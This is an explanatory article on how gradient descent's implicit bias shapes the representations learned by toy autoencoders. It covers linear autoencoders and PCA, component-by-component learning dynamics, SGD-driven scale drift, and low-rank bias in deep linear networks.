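# Implicit bias of gradient descent toward sparse or low-dimensional representations in toy autoencoders

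## What are a toy autoencoder, sparse data and an implicit bias?

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder converts the input into a list of numbers in a hidden layer, called the code, and a decoder computes a reconstruction of the input from the code. In a toy autoencoder, both parts are very simple, often a single matrix each, so researchers can work out the course of training exactly or repeat it many times. The data are usually synthetic, so researchers know what structure they contain.

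Much of the work on toy autoencoders uses sparse data, in which most entries of each input are zero. Such data have a short description, which is a list of the few nonzero entries. A trained autoencoder may not learn this description, because the training objective measures only how well it reconstructs the input. Many settings of the weights may do this equally well, and only some of them are organised around the sparse features. The training algorithm then determines which solution is reached, and its tendency to reach some rather than others is its implicit bias.

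Interpretability researchers try to work out what trained networks compute, and they would like single neurons or directions to stand for single features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this seems to be rare in large language models. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If the directions in a trained network partly reflect its random starting weights, researchers would be wrong to read them as facts about the data.

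### Encoder, code and decoder

Most of the models in this literature are variants of the two-layer autoencoder in Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*. The input x has d entries and the code z has n. An encoder matrix B acts on the input, an activation function σ acts on each entry of the result, and a decoder matrix A maps the code back:

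z = σ(Bx),  x̂ = Az.

If σ is the identity, the autoencoder is linear. Other common choices are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which replaces negative values with zero; the sign function, which keeps one bit per code entry; and the hard threshold, which keeps t if its absolute value exceeds a cutoff and otherwise outputs zero. Many models also add a trainable constant before the activation, usually called a "bias", which is unrelated to implicit bias.

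Untied weights let A and B vary independently. Tied weights set A equal to the transpose of B, so each hidden unit detects a pattern in the input and adds the same pattern to the reconstruction. The smallest tied model has one unit with weight vector w and output x̂ = wσ(⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (Ghosh, Ha and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Elhage and colleagues also tie the weights, but apply the nonlinearity at the output, giving x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

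The usual loss is the squared reconstruction error. Kögler and colleagues average it over the data and divide by d, so for inputs whose entries have mean zero and variance one, the loss is 1 for a decoder that always outputs zero and 0 for a perfect one. Elhage and colleagues multiply each feature's squared error by an importance weight, so errors on some features increase the loss more than equal errors on others.

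The ratio r = n/d is the compression rate. A code is undercomplete when r is below 1 and overcomplete when r is above 1. At r = 1, a linear autoencoder can reproduce every input perfectly, but a sign autoencoder generally can't because it encodes d real numbers in only d bits.

### Four models of sparse data

Kögler and colleagues use the sparse Gaussian and sparse Rademacher distributions, and Elhage and colleagues use nonnegative features. In the dictionary model, each input is a combination of a few columns of a fixed matrix D, plus noise. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2018) and *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) both use versions of this model, and the second paper omits the noise.

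| Data model | How one input arises | Chance that an entry or feature is nonzero | Mean square of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Gaussian | each entry is 0 with probability 1 − p, otherwise a normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1/p | p | 1 |
| Sparse Rademacher | each entry is 0 with probability 1 − p, and +1/√p or −1/√p with probability p/2 each | p | 1 |
| Nonnegative features | each entry is 0 with probability 1 − p, otherwise a uniform draw from 0 to 1 | p | p/3 |
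| Dictionary | x = Ds + noise, where s has m entries and about k of them are nonzero | about k/m | depends on D and s |

The firing probability p measures density, so a small p means sparse data. With d = 200, an input has about 10 nonzero entries at p = 0.05 and about 140 at p = 0.7. Kögler and colleagues call p the "sparsity level", so in their paper a lower sparsity level means sparser data. Elhage and colleagues report S = 1 − p instead, so their 90% sparsity is p = 0.1. Rangamani and colleagues use p as an exponent, with at most h^p of the dictionary's h columns active. For h = 256 and p = 0.1, that is fewer than two active columns, whereas a firing probability of 0.1 would give about 26.

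The scaling by 1/p and 1/√p in the first two models keeps the variance of each entry at one whatever p is. The entries are also independent with mean zero, so the covariance matrix is always the identity. Sparsity changes only statistics beyond the mean and covariance, such as the average absolute value of an entry.

Dictionary models need a condition that keeps the columns of D distinguishable. Nguyen and colleagues give each column length one and require incoherence, meaning that the inner product of any two columns is at most μ/√d in absolute value for some constant μ. The dictionary may be overcomplete, with more columns than the input has entries. Ghosh and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the columns are perpendicular and each data point is exactly one of them.

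### Gradient descent and its implicit bias

Gradient descent starts from some weights w₀, usually random, and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ),

where η is the step size. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from the whole training set. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it at each step from a random subset smaller than the training set, which makes the steps noisy. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the smooth path dw/dt = −∇L(w).

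Theorists often prefer gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. However, Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that finite steps and mini-batch noise introduce biases that gradient flow lacks, so a theorem about gradient flow may not hold for an actual training run. Another idealisation removes the sampling noise by assuming an infinitely large batch. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call this population gradient descent, which follows the average loss over the whole data distribution.

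Adding a term to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, can favour simple networks explicitly. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others without such a term. For example, a problem with two weights might have the single requirement w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, with loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². The loss is zero along an entire line, which includes (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2). The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can move only along that direction. With a small enough step size, it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 2), and from (3, 0) to (3.4, 0.8).

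Each endpoint is the point on the line closest to where training started. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove the general version in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*: in linear regression with more weights than data points, gradient descent that converges to zero loss ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its start. The loss has no term for this distance. Training that starts from zero reaches neither of the two sparse solutions, which each have a weight equal to zero.

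The result changes if we write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², start every uᵢ and vᵢ at the same tiny value, and run gradient flow on u and v. Vardi explains that as the starting value shrinks, the flow tends to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. In this example, that solution is the sparse point (0, 2.5). With a very large starting value, the flow tends to (1, 2) again. The implicit bias therefore depends on the algorithm, the parameterisation and the starting point, so "gradient descent prefers sparse solutions" is too vague to be true or false without specifying the last two.

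### What "sparse" can mean, and what can cause it

Autoencoders have the same kind of freedom. A linear autoencoder with d = n = 200 reconstructs its data perfectly whether B is the identity matrix or a random rotation, as long as A is the transpose of B. If the data has p = 0.05, the identity produces codes with about 10 nonzero entries, while the rotation makes practically all 200 entries nonzero for almost any input. The identity is a feature-aligned solution, meaning that each hidden direction matches one true feature of the data, up to order and sign. The rotation is a random-rotation solution, meaning that the hidden directions are perpendicular and have length one but are unrelated to the features.

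These two encoders differ in alignment and in how many units are active per input, but both use all 200 dimensions of the code. The number of dimensions used is a separate property, which for a linear encoder can be measured by the rank of B, the number of independent directions it preserves. An encoder that kept 20 random directions would use few dimensions, but nearly all of its 20 units would be active all the time. People discussing this subject call all three properties "sparse" or "simple".

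*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) describes a sparse code as one in which few units respond to any single sample but every unit responds to some sample. This definition excludes networks whose units are mostly dead. Nguyen and colleagues measure alignment by matching learned columns to dictionary columns, allowing for reordering and, where appropriate, sign flips, and checking whether each pair lies within a distance δ. Ghosh and colleagues use "sparse" for a weight vector that combines only a few training points, which in their setting amounts to alignment because the training points are the features.

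Each property can have several causes, and only one of them is the optimiser.

| Property | Bottleneck | Loss | Explicit penalty | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions used | a code of size n has at most n dimensions | further dimensions would not reduce the error | a penalty on large weights can shrink less useful directions | training may stop at a low-rank solution when others fit as well |
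| Few units active per input | limits the number of units, not the share that are active | codes with few active units may give lower error | a penalty or cap on activity imposes it | training may end at such a code among equally good ones |
| Alignment with single features | not sufficient, since a rotated encoder fits through the same bottleneck | aligned weights may give lower error | a penalty on activity can favour aligned weights, which activate fewer units | training may end at aligned weights among equally good ones |

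The decoder influences the code through the loss, because what the decoder can compute determines which codes allow a good reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders belong in the explicit-penalty column, since they have a built-in penalty or limit on active units. In the classical formulation of dictionary learning, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the code, and *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* identifies that term as what makes the code sparse.

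One can attribute a result to the optimiser only if the other causes are held fixed. If training reliably ends at one of two solutions with equal loss, that is evidence of an implicit bias. So is an endpoint that changes when the experimenter changes only the batch size, the step size or the starting weights. If the aligned solution has the lower loss, reaching it shows little more than that the optimiser works, and getting stuck at the worse solution would be more informative. Some algorithms are harder to classify. Kögler and colleagues rescale the rows of B to length one after every step, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise normalise columns. Neither operation is a penalty in the loss, but both explicitly exclude certain weights.

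### Distance from the starting weights

Gradient descent can carry some of its starting point into the final solution. For a single weight vector, the natural measure of how much survives is the cosine similarity between its initial and final values, ⟨w₀, w⟩/(‖w₀‖‖w‖). It equals 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Two unrelated random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√d, or 0.07 for d = 200, so in high dimensions even a cosine of 0.5 would be strong evidence that the final vector retains some of its starting direction.

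Another measure is the relative change ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖, which *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) tracks across training regimes. Unlike the cosine, this measure is affected by changes in length, so a vector that grows tenfold without turning has a relative change of 9 but a cosine of 1.

The singular value decomposition writes the initial encoder as B(0) = US(0)Vᵀ. The columns of V and U, called singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in the input and the code respectively, and S(0) contains the factors by which B(0) stretches each input direction when mapping it to the matching code direction. Kögler and colleagues compare the encoder at a later time t with US(t)Vᵀ, which keeps the initial U and V. If the difference is small, training has changed how much the encoder stretches each direction, but not the directions themselves.

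Staying close to the start has a more formal counterpart in lazy training, a term from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Write h(w) for the function that the network computes with weights w, and replace it by its linear approximation around w₀. Any smooth model follows its approximation for the first few steps. Training is lazy when the two paths stay close until the end, so that the loss falls substantially while the weights hardly move. For squared loss with target y*, a sufficient condition is that

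κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of h with respect to the weights. Multiplying the network's output by a large factor α shrinks κ in proportion to 1/α, provided the initial output stays bounded. Larger starting weights do the same in many networks, under the same proviso. The proviso matters for tied linear autoencoders, whose initial output WᵀWx grows along with the weights.

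In feature learning, by contrast, the weights move to directions that the data determine. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts a fixed representation with a task-specific, low-dimensional one, and describes a continuum between them that depends on the scale of the initial weights. Feature learning has no agreed definition, but according to Simon and colleagues, everyone accepts that it at least requires the hidden activations for a given input to change during training.

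That minimum is a weak test for a toy autoencoder. The vector that grows tenfold without turning meets it, because its activations also grow tenfold, and its training is not lazy. But its direction still comes entirely from the random start. Ghosh and colleagues therefore measure feature learning by how far the final direction has turned from the initial one, which is a stricter test than whether the weights have moved.

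## What does gradient descent learn in a linear autoencoder?

The reconstruction of a linear autoencoder is simply x̂ = ABx. Researchers can follow its training almost exactly, which makes it the easiest model in which to separate the effect of the optimiser from the effects of the loss and the bottleneck. Suppose the data have mean zero. For one input, the squared error ‖(I − AB)x‖² equals tr[(I − AB)xxᵀ(I − AB)ᵀ], where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. Averaging over inputs, and halving to keep later formulas tidy, gives

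L = ½ tr[(I − AB)Σ(I − AB)ᵀ],

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix. Nothing else about the data enters L, and so nothing else enters its gradients. Gradient flow obeys

dA/dt = (I − AB)ΣBᵀ,  dB/dt = Aᵀ(I − AB)Σ.

If two datasets have the same covariance, full-batch training from the same initial weights follows the same path on both, even if one is sparse and the other dense.

### The best solution is a projection

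The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions called the principal components, and the eigenvalue λ of each one is the variance of the data along it. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the components with the largest variances. When the code has fewer dimensions than the input, the loss is lowest when the map AB projects each input onto the top n components. The remaining loss is half the total variance of the components left out.

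Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that every point where the gradient of a linear autoencoder's loss vanishes is either a global minimum or a saddle, from which some direction leads downhill. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) restate the result in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Suppose the data have three components with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and the code has size two. The best map keeps the first and second components and has loss 0.125. Training could pause at a worse map that keeps the first and third, with loss 0.5, or the second and third, with loss 2. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) prove a formula in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that gives one independent downhill direction at the first of these worse maps and two at the second.

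Reaching the PCA subspace is therefore not evidence of an implicit bias, because the bottleneck forces the network to discard some directions in the data and the loss determines which ones.

With tied weights, however, gradient descent from a large initialization can fail to reach the PCA solution. A tied unit whose weight vector has squared length a multiplies the input's component along that vector by a, leaving an error of (1 − a) times the component. If a is above 2, this error is larger than if the unit output zero, and gradient descent can reduce it by turning the vector toward directions in which the training data don't vary. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, derive when units get stuck in such directions, in the limit of a large network whose code is much narrower than its input. Units that start with a squared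 length of 2 or less always turn back toward the leading components. If they start at 10 and the data are Gaussian, they stay stuck when the training set has fewer than 0.4 samples per input dimension.

### Learning one component at a time

The optimiser has more influence on the order in which the network learns the components. To see this, choose starting weights that treat the components separately. If V holds the principal components as columns, Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, set B = RD₁Vᵀ and A = VD₂Rᵀ, where R is any rotation of the code and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal. Gradient flow then changes only the diagonal entries. For a component with variance λ, write b for its encoder entry and a for its decoder entry. The loss contains the term ½λ(1 − ab)², so

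da/dt = λb(1 − ab),  db/dt = λa(1 − ab).

The product s = ab is the fraction of the component that the network reproduces, from 0 for nothing to 1 for all of it. Its rate of change is λ(a² + b²)(1 − s). Gradient flow also keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start balanced, with a = b, stay balanced. In that case a² + b² = 2s, and

ds/dt = 2λs(1 − s).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth. When s is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2λ, and it levels off as it approaches 1. From a starting value s₀, the solution is s(t) = 1/(1 + (1/s₀ − 1)e^(−2λt)), which reaches one half at

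t = ln(1/s₀ − 1)/(2λ).

For s₀ = 0.001 the logarithm is about 6.9, and the three components from the earlier example behave as follows.

| Variance λ | Time to reach s = 0.5 | Time from s = 0.1 to s = 0.9 | s at t = 2 | s at t = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.4 to 4.6 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 13.8 | 9.4 to 18.2 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The network nearly finishes learning each component before it makes visible progress on the next. If the code has room for all three components, the loss starts at about 2.6, drops to a plateau near 0.625, drops again to a plateau near 0.125, and finally goes to zero. Stopping at t = 2 gives a map that is close to rank one, and stopping at t = 7 gives one close to rank two, although the loss has no term favouring low rank and the bottleneck doesn't require it. This preference for low rank comes from the optimiser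 and is temporary, since a network with n = d eventually learns every direction in which the data vary.

Learning the components one at a time also requires a small s₀. Reducing s₀ lengthens the wait for every component in the same proportion, but the time each one takes to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 stays at about 2.2/λ. With s₀ = 0.1, all three components are already rising at time zero, and their curves overlap. The variances must also differ, since components with equal variance and equal s₀ rise together.

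Tying the weights doubles the rate to 4λ, as in Golikov and colleagues' equations, because a single weight vector then both encodes and decodes, and so receives both gradients. The order of learning stays the same.

The sequential picture comes mainly from Saxe and colleagues, who derived it for linear networks that map inputs to separate targets. They assumed inputs with identity covariance and found that the network learns each input-output relationship in a time inversely proportional to its strength. In an autoencoder, that assumption would make all the components equally strong, so the version above uses the equations of Pretorius and colleagues with the input noise set to zero. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) extended the analysis to finite gradient steps and somewhat less restrictive starting weights.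 Arora and colleagues studied a related effect in deeper linear networks.

Real training doesn't start with weights that already line up with the principal components. To check how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and its learning curves stayed close to the formula's predictions. A network with a tanh nonlinearity also followed the formula on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. Pretorius and colleagues found that their equations approximate training on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs.

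The ordering can fail, however. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on the Ising model, a model of interacting magnetic spins. The researchers projected the reconstruction error onto the top 13 principal components and found that the networks learned them mostly at the same time. A gap in variance is therefore not enough to predict that an autoencoder will learn components sequentially.

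### Why sparsity makes no difference

The sparse Gaussian and sparse Rademacher data have covariance I for every p, so a linear autoencoder trained on the average loss behaves identically at p = 0.05 and p = 1. For nonnegative features, the covariance is (p/3 − p²/4)I once trainable constants have absorbed the mean, so p changes the speed of training but not the solution it reaches.

With covariance I, all directions have the same variance, so PCA does not single out a subspace. Every projection onto n dimensions has the same loss, which is 1 − r in the normalisation of Kögler and colleagues. Suppose d = 200, n = 100, and the input has a single nonzero entry. A feature-aligned encoder reproduces the entry perfectly if it keeps that coordinate and loses it completely otherwise. A random projection returns the entry at roughly half its value and spreads small errors over the other 199 coordinates,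 for a total squared error of about half the entry's square. Averaged over which coordinate is nonzero, the two encoders have the same squared error.

The starting weights decide between them. For tied weights, gradient flow on this loss is

dB/dt = 2(I − BBᵀ)B.

The right-hand side only combines existing rows of B, so the rows stay in the subspace they spanned at the start. In terms of the singular value decomposition B(0) = US(0)Vᵀ, the directions U and V stay fixed while every nonzero singular value goes to 1. The final encoder is UVᵀ, which for a random start is a random-rotation solution. Golikov and colleagues similarly prove that, for large networks whose training data have a covariance that approaches the identity, nonzero eigenvalues of BᵀB tend to 1 and zero eigenvalues stay at zero.

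UVᵀ is also the closest to B(0) of all encoders with perpendicular rows of length one, so training ends at the nearest solution, as it does in linear regression. For Gaussian starting weights with d = 200 and n = 100, the cosine similarity between a row's initial and final directions is about 0.93, even if training starts from tiny weights and lengthens the row a thousandfold. When the weights are untied and start small, B and Aᵀ first grow toward a multiple of their average, and the subspace then depends on both random matrices.

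This is a clear example of implicit bias, but the bias doesn't favour sparse features. Gradient descent would reach a feature-aligned solution only if the starting encoder already spanned a set of coordinate axes and its rows lined up with them.

The covariance of a training set or mini-batch only approximates I, and the measured variances are noisier for sparser data. The square of a sparse Gaussian entry has variance 3/p − 1, which is 2 for dense data (p = 1) and 59 at p = 0.05. A linear autoencoder trained for long enough on a fixed sample will learn the leading components of this sampling noise, which differ from one sample to the next.

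Linear autoencoders miss sparsity, along with any other structure that does not affect the covariance of the data. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs data with two hidden factors that depend on each other but are uncorrelated. The first factor adds variance along its direction, while the second does not affect the covariance and appears only in higher-order averages. For any data distribution, the best tied linear autoencoder with one unit points along the leading eigenvector of the covariance, so here it finds the first factor and misses the second. A single unit with a suitable nonlinearity can recover both.

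The linear network has lower reconstruction error on new data, even though the nonlinear one represents the hidden structure better. A researcher who chose between them by test loss would therefore choose the one with the worse representation. Conde Mendes and colleagues don't study sparse inputs, but their example shows that a network only slightly more complicated than a linear one may be able to learn information absent from the covariance.

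### The subspace is fixed, but the hidden units aren't

Even when the variances differ and the top subspace is unique, the loss does not determine a basis for that subspace. Multiplying the encoder B by any invertible matrix G and the decoder A by G⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged, since (AG⁻¹)(GB) = AB. A code with one principal component per hidden unit can therefore have the same loss as a code in which every unit mixes all of them.

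In the exactly solvable case, the initialization determines how the hidden units mix the components, because the rotation R in B = RD₁Vᵀ doesn't change during training. So although the network learns the components one at a time, no single hidden unit has to correspond to any of them.

A common explicit penalty removes part of this freedom. L2 regularisation, or weight decay, adds a multiple γ of the summed squared weights to the loss. Kunin and colleagues prove three consequences:

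- At every point where the gradient vanishes, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, even if the experimenter didn't tie them.
- The only remaining freedom in the code is a rotation or reflection. Stretching or skewing the code now costs something.
- With a penalty of (γ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) added to L, the best network reproduces a component of variance λ with strength 1 − γ/λ, and drops it entirely if λ is below γ.

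For variances 4, 1 and 0.25 and γ = 0.5, the strengths are 0.875, 0.5 and 0. The penalty removes the third component however long training continues, whereas the unpenalised network learned it late. Adding noise to the inputs also weakens the components but doesn't remove any. Pretorius and colleagues show that noise of variance v reduces the strength to λ/(λ + v), so v = 1 would give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

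The penalty makes the principal components recoverable after training, up to sign, from the singular value decomposition of the decoder. Plaut reported in 2018, with a theorem and experiments, that they could be recovered this way from a trained plain linear autoencoder. The result surprised Kunin and colleagues and led them to study the subject, because the symmetry of the plain loss should prevent such recovery. They read the code and found that the training had used L2 regularisation, which explained the result. The theorem was then retracted.

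A rotation can still mix the principal components across hidden units, so looking at one unit at a time may not reveal them. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, remove this ambiguity by penalising the hidden units unequally. They prove that the loss is then lowest when the unit with the smallest penalty encodes the component with the most variance, the unit with the next smallest penalty encodes the next component, and so on. This solution is unique up to sign, and there are no other local minima.

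Gradient descent takes a long time to get there. It finds the right subspace quickly, because errors of scale cost a lot, and then has to turn the code within that subspace, where the loss is almost flat. The standard measure of this difficulty is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to it. Bao and colleagues show that even with the best choice of penalties it is at least

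2(n − 1)(λ₁ − λₙ)(Σᵢ(λᵢ − λₙ))/(λ₁λₙ),

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n − 1. For ten components with variances 10, 9, … , 1 the bound is about 580, and for twenty with variances 20, 19, … , 1 it is about 6,200. A second scheme, which trains the network to reconstruct from only its first few hidden units, has a condition number that grows at least as the square of the code size.

Their experiments support this. On MNIST with a code of size 20, uniform L2 regularisation never aligned the units, and the unequal penalties did so only slowly under gradient descent with momentum. On synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, Adam sped up both schemes, but with large codes neither reached even modest alignment within 50,000 passes through the data. A modified update that adds an explicit rotation of the code at every step worked well. The rotation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and the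 modified update isn't the gradient of any loss.

These methods also would not find sparse features of equal variance, because they sort directions by variance, and every direction has the same variance when the covariance is I. According to *PCAE* (2026), they also stop working once the network is nonlinear. Alignment in a linear autoencoder therefore requires a method that explicitly enforces it. The hidden units then align with principal components, which match the true features only if the features are perpendicular and have different variances.

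### SGD keeps moving after the loss has settled

Doubling the decoder and halving the encoder leaves AB unchanged, and gradient flow conserves the difference AᵀA − BBᵀ, so the starting weights fix the balance between the two layers throughout training. Mini-batch SGD does not conserve this difference. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that once an undercomplete network has reached the PCA solution, SGD consistently makes the decoder larger and the encoder smaller.

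At the PCA solution, the reconstruction is the part of x inside the top subspace, and the error is the perpendicular part, x⊥. The decoder maps every code into this subspace, so changing the encoder only moves the reconstruction within it, which can't reduce a perpendicular error. The encoder gradient for a mini-batch with covariance Σ̂ is Aᵀ(AB − I)Σ̂. Here Aᵀ(AB − I) is zero, so the gradient vanishes for every mini-batch, not just on average.

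Changing the decoder can tilt its columns out of the subspace, toward the missing part of the data, x⊥. The decoder's gradient is minus the mini-batch average of x⊥zᵀ, where z = Bx is the code. Over the whole distribution, this average is zero because x⊥ and z are uncorrelated. In a small batch they are slightly correlated by chance, so a gradient step tilts the columns to fit that correlation, which differs from batch to batch.

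These random pushes don't cancel in their effect on the scale. One step of SGD with step size η changes AᵀA − BBᵀ by

η²[(∇_A L̂)ᵀ(∇_A L̂) − (∇_B L̂)(∇_B L̂)ᵀ],

where L̂ is the mini-batch loss. The second term is zero at the PCA solution and the first can't be negative, so the balance can only shift toward the decoder. The shift is slow. Deviations from the PCA solution die out over about 1/η steps, while the scale changes appreciably over about b/η² steps for batches of size b. With η = 0.005 and b = 32, which Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth use in one simulation, those are 200 steps and 1.3 million.

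For Gaussian data, the variance of each retained component, multiplied by the total variance left out, drives the drift along that component. The decoder's squared length along the component eventually grows like the square root of time. This growth stops because a larger decoder makes the loss more sharply curved with respect to the encoder, and gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds about 2/η. The components reach this limit one after another and all stop at nearly the same squared length, about 2/(ηλ₁). With η = 0.02 and a top variance of λ₁ = 12, that is a little over 8, compared with 1 for a balanced network.

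The simulations used 20 input dimensions, a code of size 10 and fresh Gaussian samples at every step, and matched both the predicted growth and the predicted ceiling. An autoencoder with 40 hidden units showed no systematic drift toward large decoders, because it can reconstruct its input perfectly and so has no remaining error to drive decoder growth. Preliminary runs with ReLU units and a code of size 10 also drifted toward large decoders.

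Since AB stays essentially the same throughout, this is an implicit bias of SGD among solutions that perform equally well. It is unrelated to sparse or low-dimensional codes, but it can mislead someone measuring them. The code shrinks with the encoder, so counting the units whose activity exceeds a fixed cutoff would suggest that the code was becoming sparser. The relative change in the weights would also keep rising long after the network had stopped learning anything about the data.

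The theory assumes a gap between the smallest retained variance and the largest one left out, but sparse data with covariance I have no gap. The encoder gradient still vanishes in that case, but no restoring force holds the decoder to a particular subspace, so mini-batch noise could gradually rotate the subspace. That noise depends on averages of products of four data entries, and hence on p. Sparsity could therefore influence even a linear autoencoder trained with SGD, but this does not establish whether it would steer the hidden directions toward the features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that batch size can determine the final direction of a single neuron, but their neuron is nonlinear.

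## Does training use fewer dimensions or fewer active units than the code allows?

A narrow bottleneck forces an autoencoder to compress, so a clean test of implicit bias gives the code more dimensions than the data need and checks whether training leaves some unused. The usual measure is the rank of the code's covariance matrix, counted as the number of singular values that are not close to zero.

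If data lie in a 5-dimensional subspace, a linear encoder's codes span at most 5 dimensions whatever its weights are, so the low dimension is not evidence of an effect of training. A nonlinear encoder can map the same data onto a curved surface that extends in every dimension of a larger code space. Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, trained an ordinary ReLU autoencoder on 5-dimensional noise placed in a 20-dimensional space, and its code used essentially all 20 dimensions. Gradient descent therefore has no general bias toward codes with few dimensions, but such a bias does appear when the network contains several linear layers in a row.

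### Why a product of matrices favours low rank

A product W = W_N···W₁ of N square matrices can represent exactly the same linear maps as a single matrix, but gradient descent moves through those maps differently. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive the difference for gradient flow from balanced weights, which satisfy Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for each pair of neighbours. Let σ be a singular value of the product, and let g be the rate at which the loss would fall per unit increase in σ. Then

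dσ/dt = N g σ^(2−2/N).

The exponent follows from assuming that each matrix contributes an equal factor a, so that σ = a^N. The gradient for one factor is g multiplied by the other N − 1 factors, or ga^(N−1). Changing that factor changes σ by a^(N−1) times as much. Adding the contributions of all N factors gives N g a^(2N−2), which is the formula above. With N = 2 and g = λ(1 − s), it is the logistic equation for a two-layer linear autoencoder.

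Under the formula, small singular values grow more slowly than large ones, and the difference is greater in deeper products. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and the second always receives half the pull of the first. This can happen when the loss depends only on a single weighted sum of the entries of W. Training ends when the first value reaches 1.

| Matrices in the product | Growth rate for a given pull | Final size of the second value |
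|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.50 |
| 2 | proportional to σ | 0.032 |
| 3 | proportional to σ^(4/3) | 0.006 |
| 4 | proportional to σ^(3/2) | 0.004 |

The result is nearly rank one for two or more matrices, although the loss has no term for rank. An earlier conjecture was that two-matrix products trained from near zero reach the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues tested this by training products to fill in 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from a subset of their entries. When they supplied few entries, gradient descent reached matrices with lower effective rank but a larger nuclear norm than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and the effect was stronger with three matrices than with two. They suspect no single norm describes the bias. For three or more matrices, the path of W cannot exactly match gradient descent on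 the same loss with any added penalty.

In a linear autoencoder whose code is large enough to represent every component of the data, the low-rank stage is temporary, so extra depth only lengthens the time between learning one component and the next. A lasting effect on rank requires a loss that solutions of different ranks can minimize equally well.

### From saddle to saddle

The bias also requires small starting weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) give the starting weights variance w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers. If γ is below 1, wide networks start close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, training is lazy, and there is no low-rank bias. If γ is above 1, they start close to the saddle at which all weights are zero. In one experiment, the networks had to complete a rank-one 30 × 30 matrix from 20%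 of its entries. Networks with large starting weights ended at nearly full-rank matrices that predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for each. With small starting weights, the test error approached zero.

Jacot and colleagues then fix the width and shrink the starting weights toward zero. They prove that gradient flow leaves the origin along a path on which every weight matrix has rank one, and approaches a critical point of rank one. This happens with probability 1 for two or three matrices, and at least ½ for more. In a wide enough network, that point is a saddle unless it minimises the loss. They conjecture that the flow then escapes to a saddle of rank two, and so on until the network fits the data. Training was consistent with this in their simulations, where a product of four matrices trained to complete a rank-3 matrix went through three plateaus. They prove only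 the first step because the flow might reach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction. With three or more matrices, the loss also has a different shape around the later saddles.

Small starting weights make training slow. With two weight matrices, shrinking the starting weights tenfold adds a constant to the time needed to leave the origin. With three matrices, it multiplies that time by 10, and with four, by 100.

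The theorem also assumes that the gradient at the origin has a unique largest singular value. For an autoencoder that gradient is −Σ, so the leading principal component must have strictly more variance than the rest. Sparse Gaussian and sparse Rademacher data violate this condition at every p. The theorem fixes the path only up to rotations of the hidden layers, so, as with two layers, it gives no reason to expect individual hidden units to match features.

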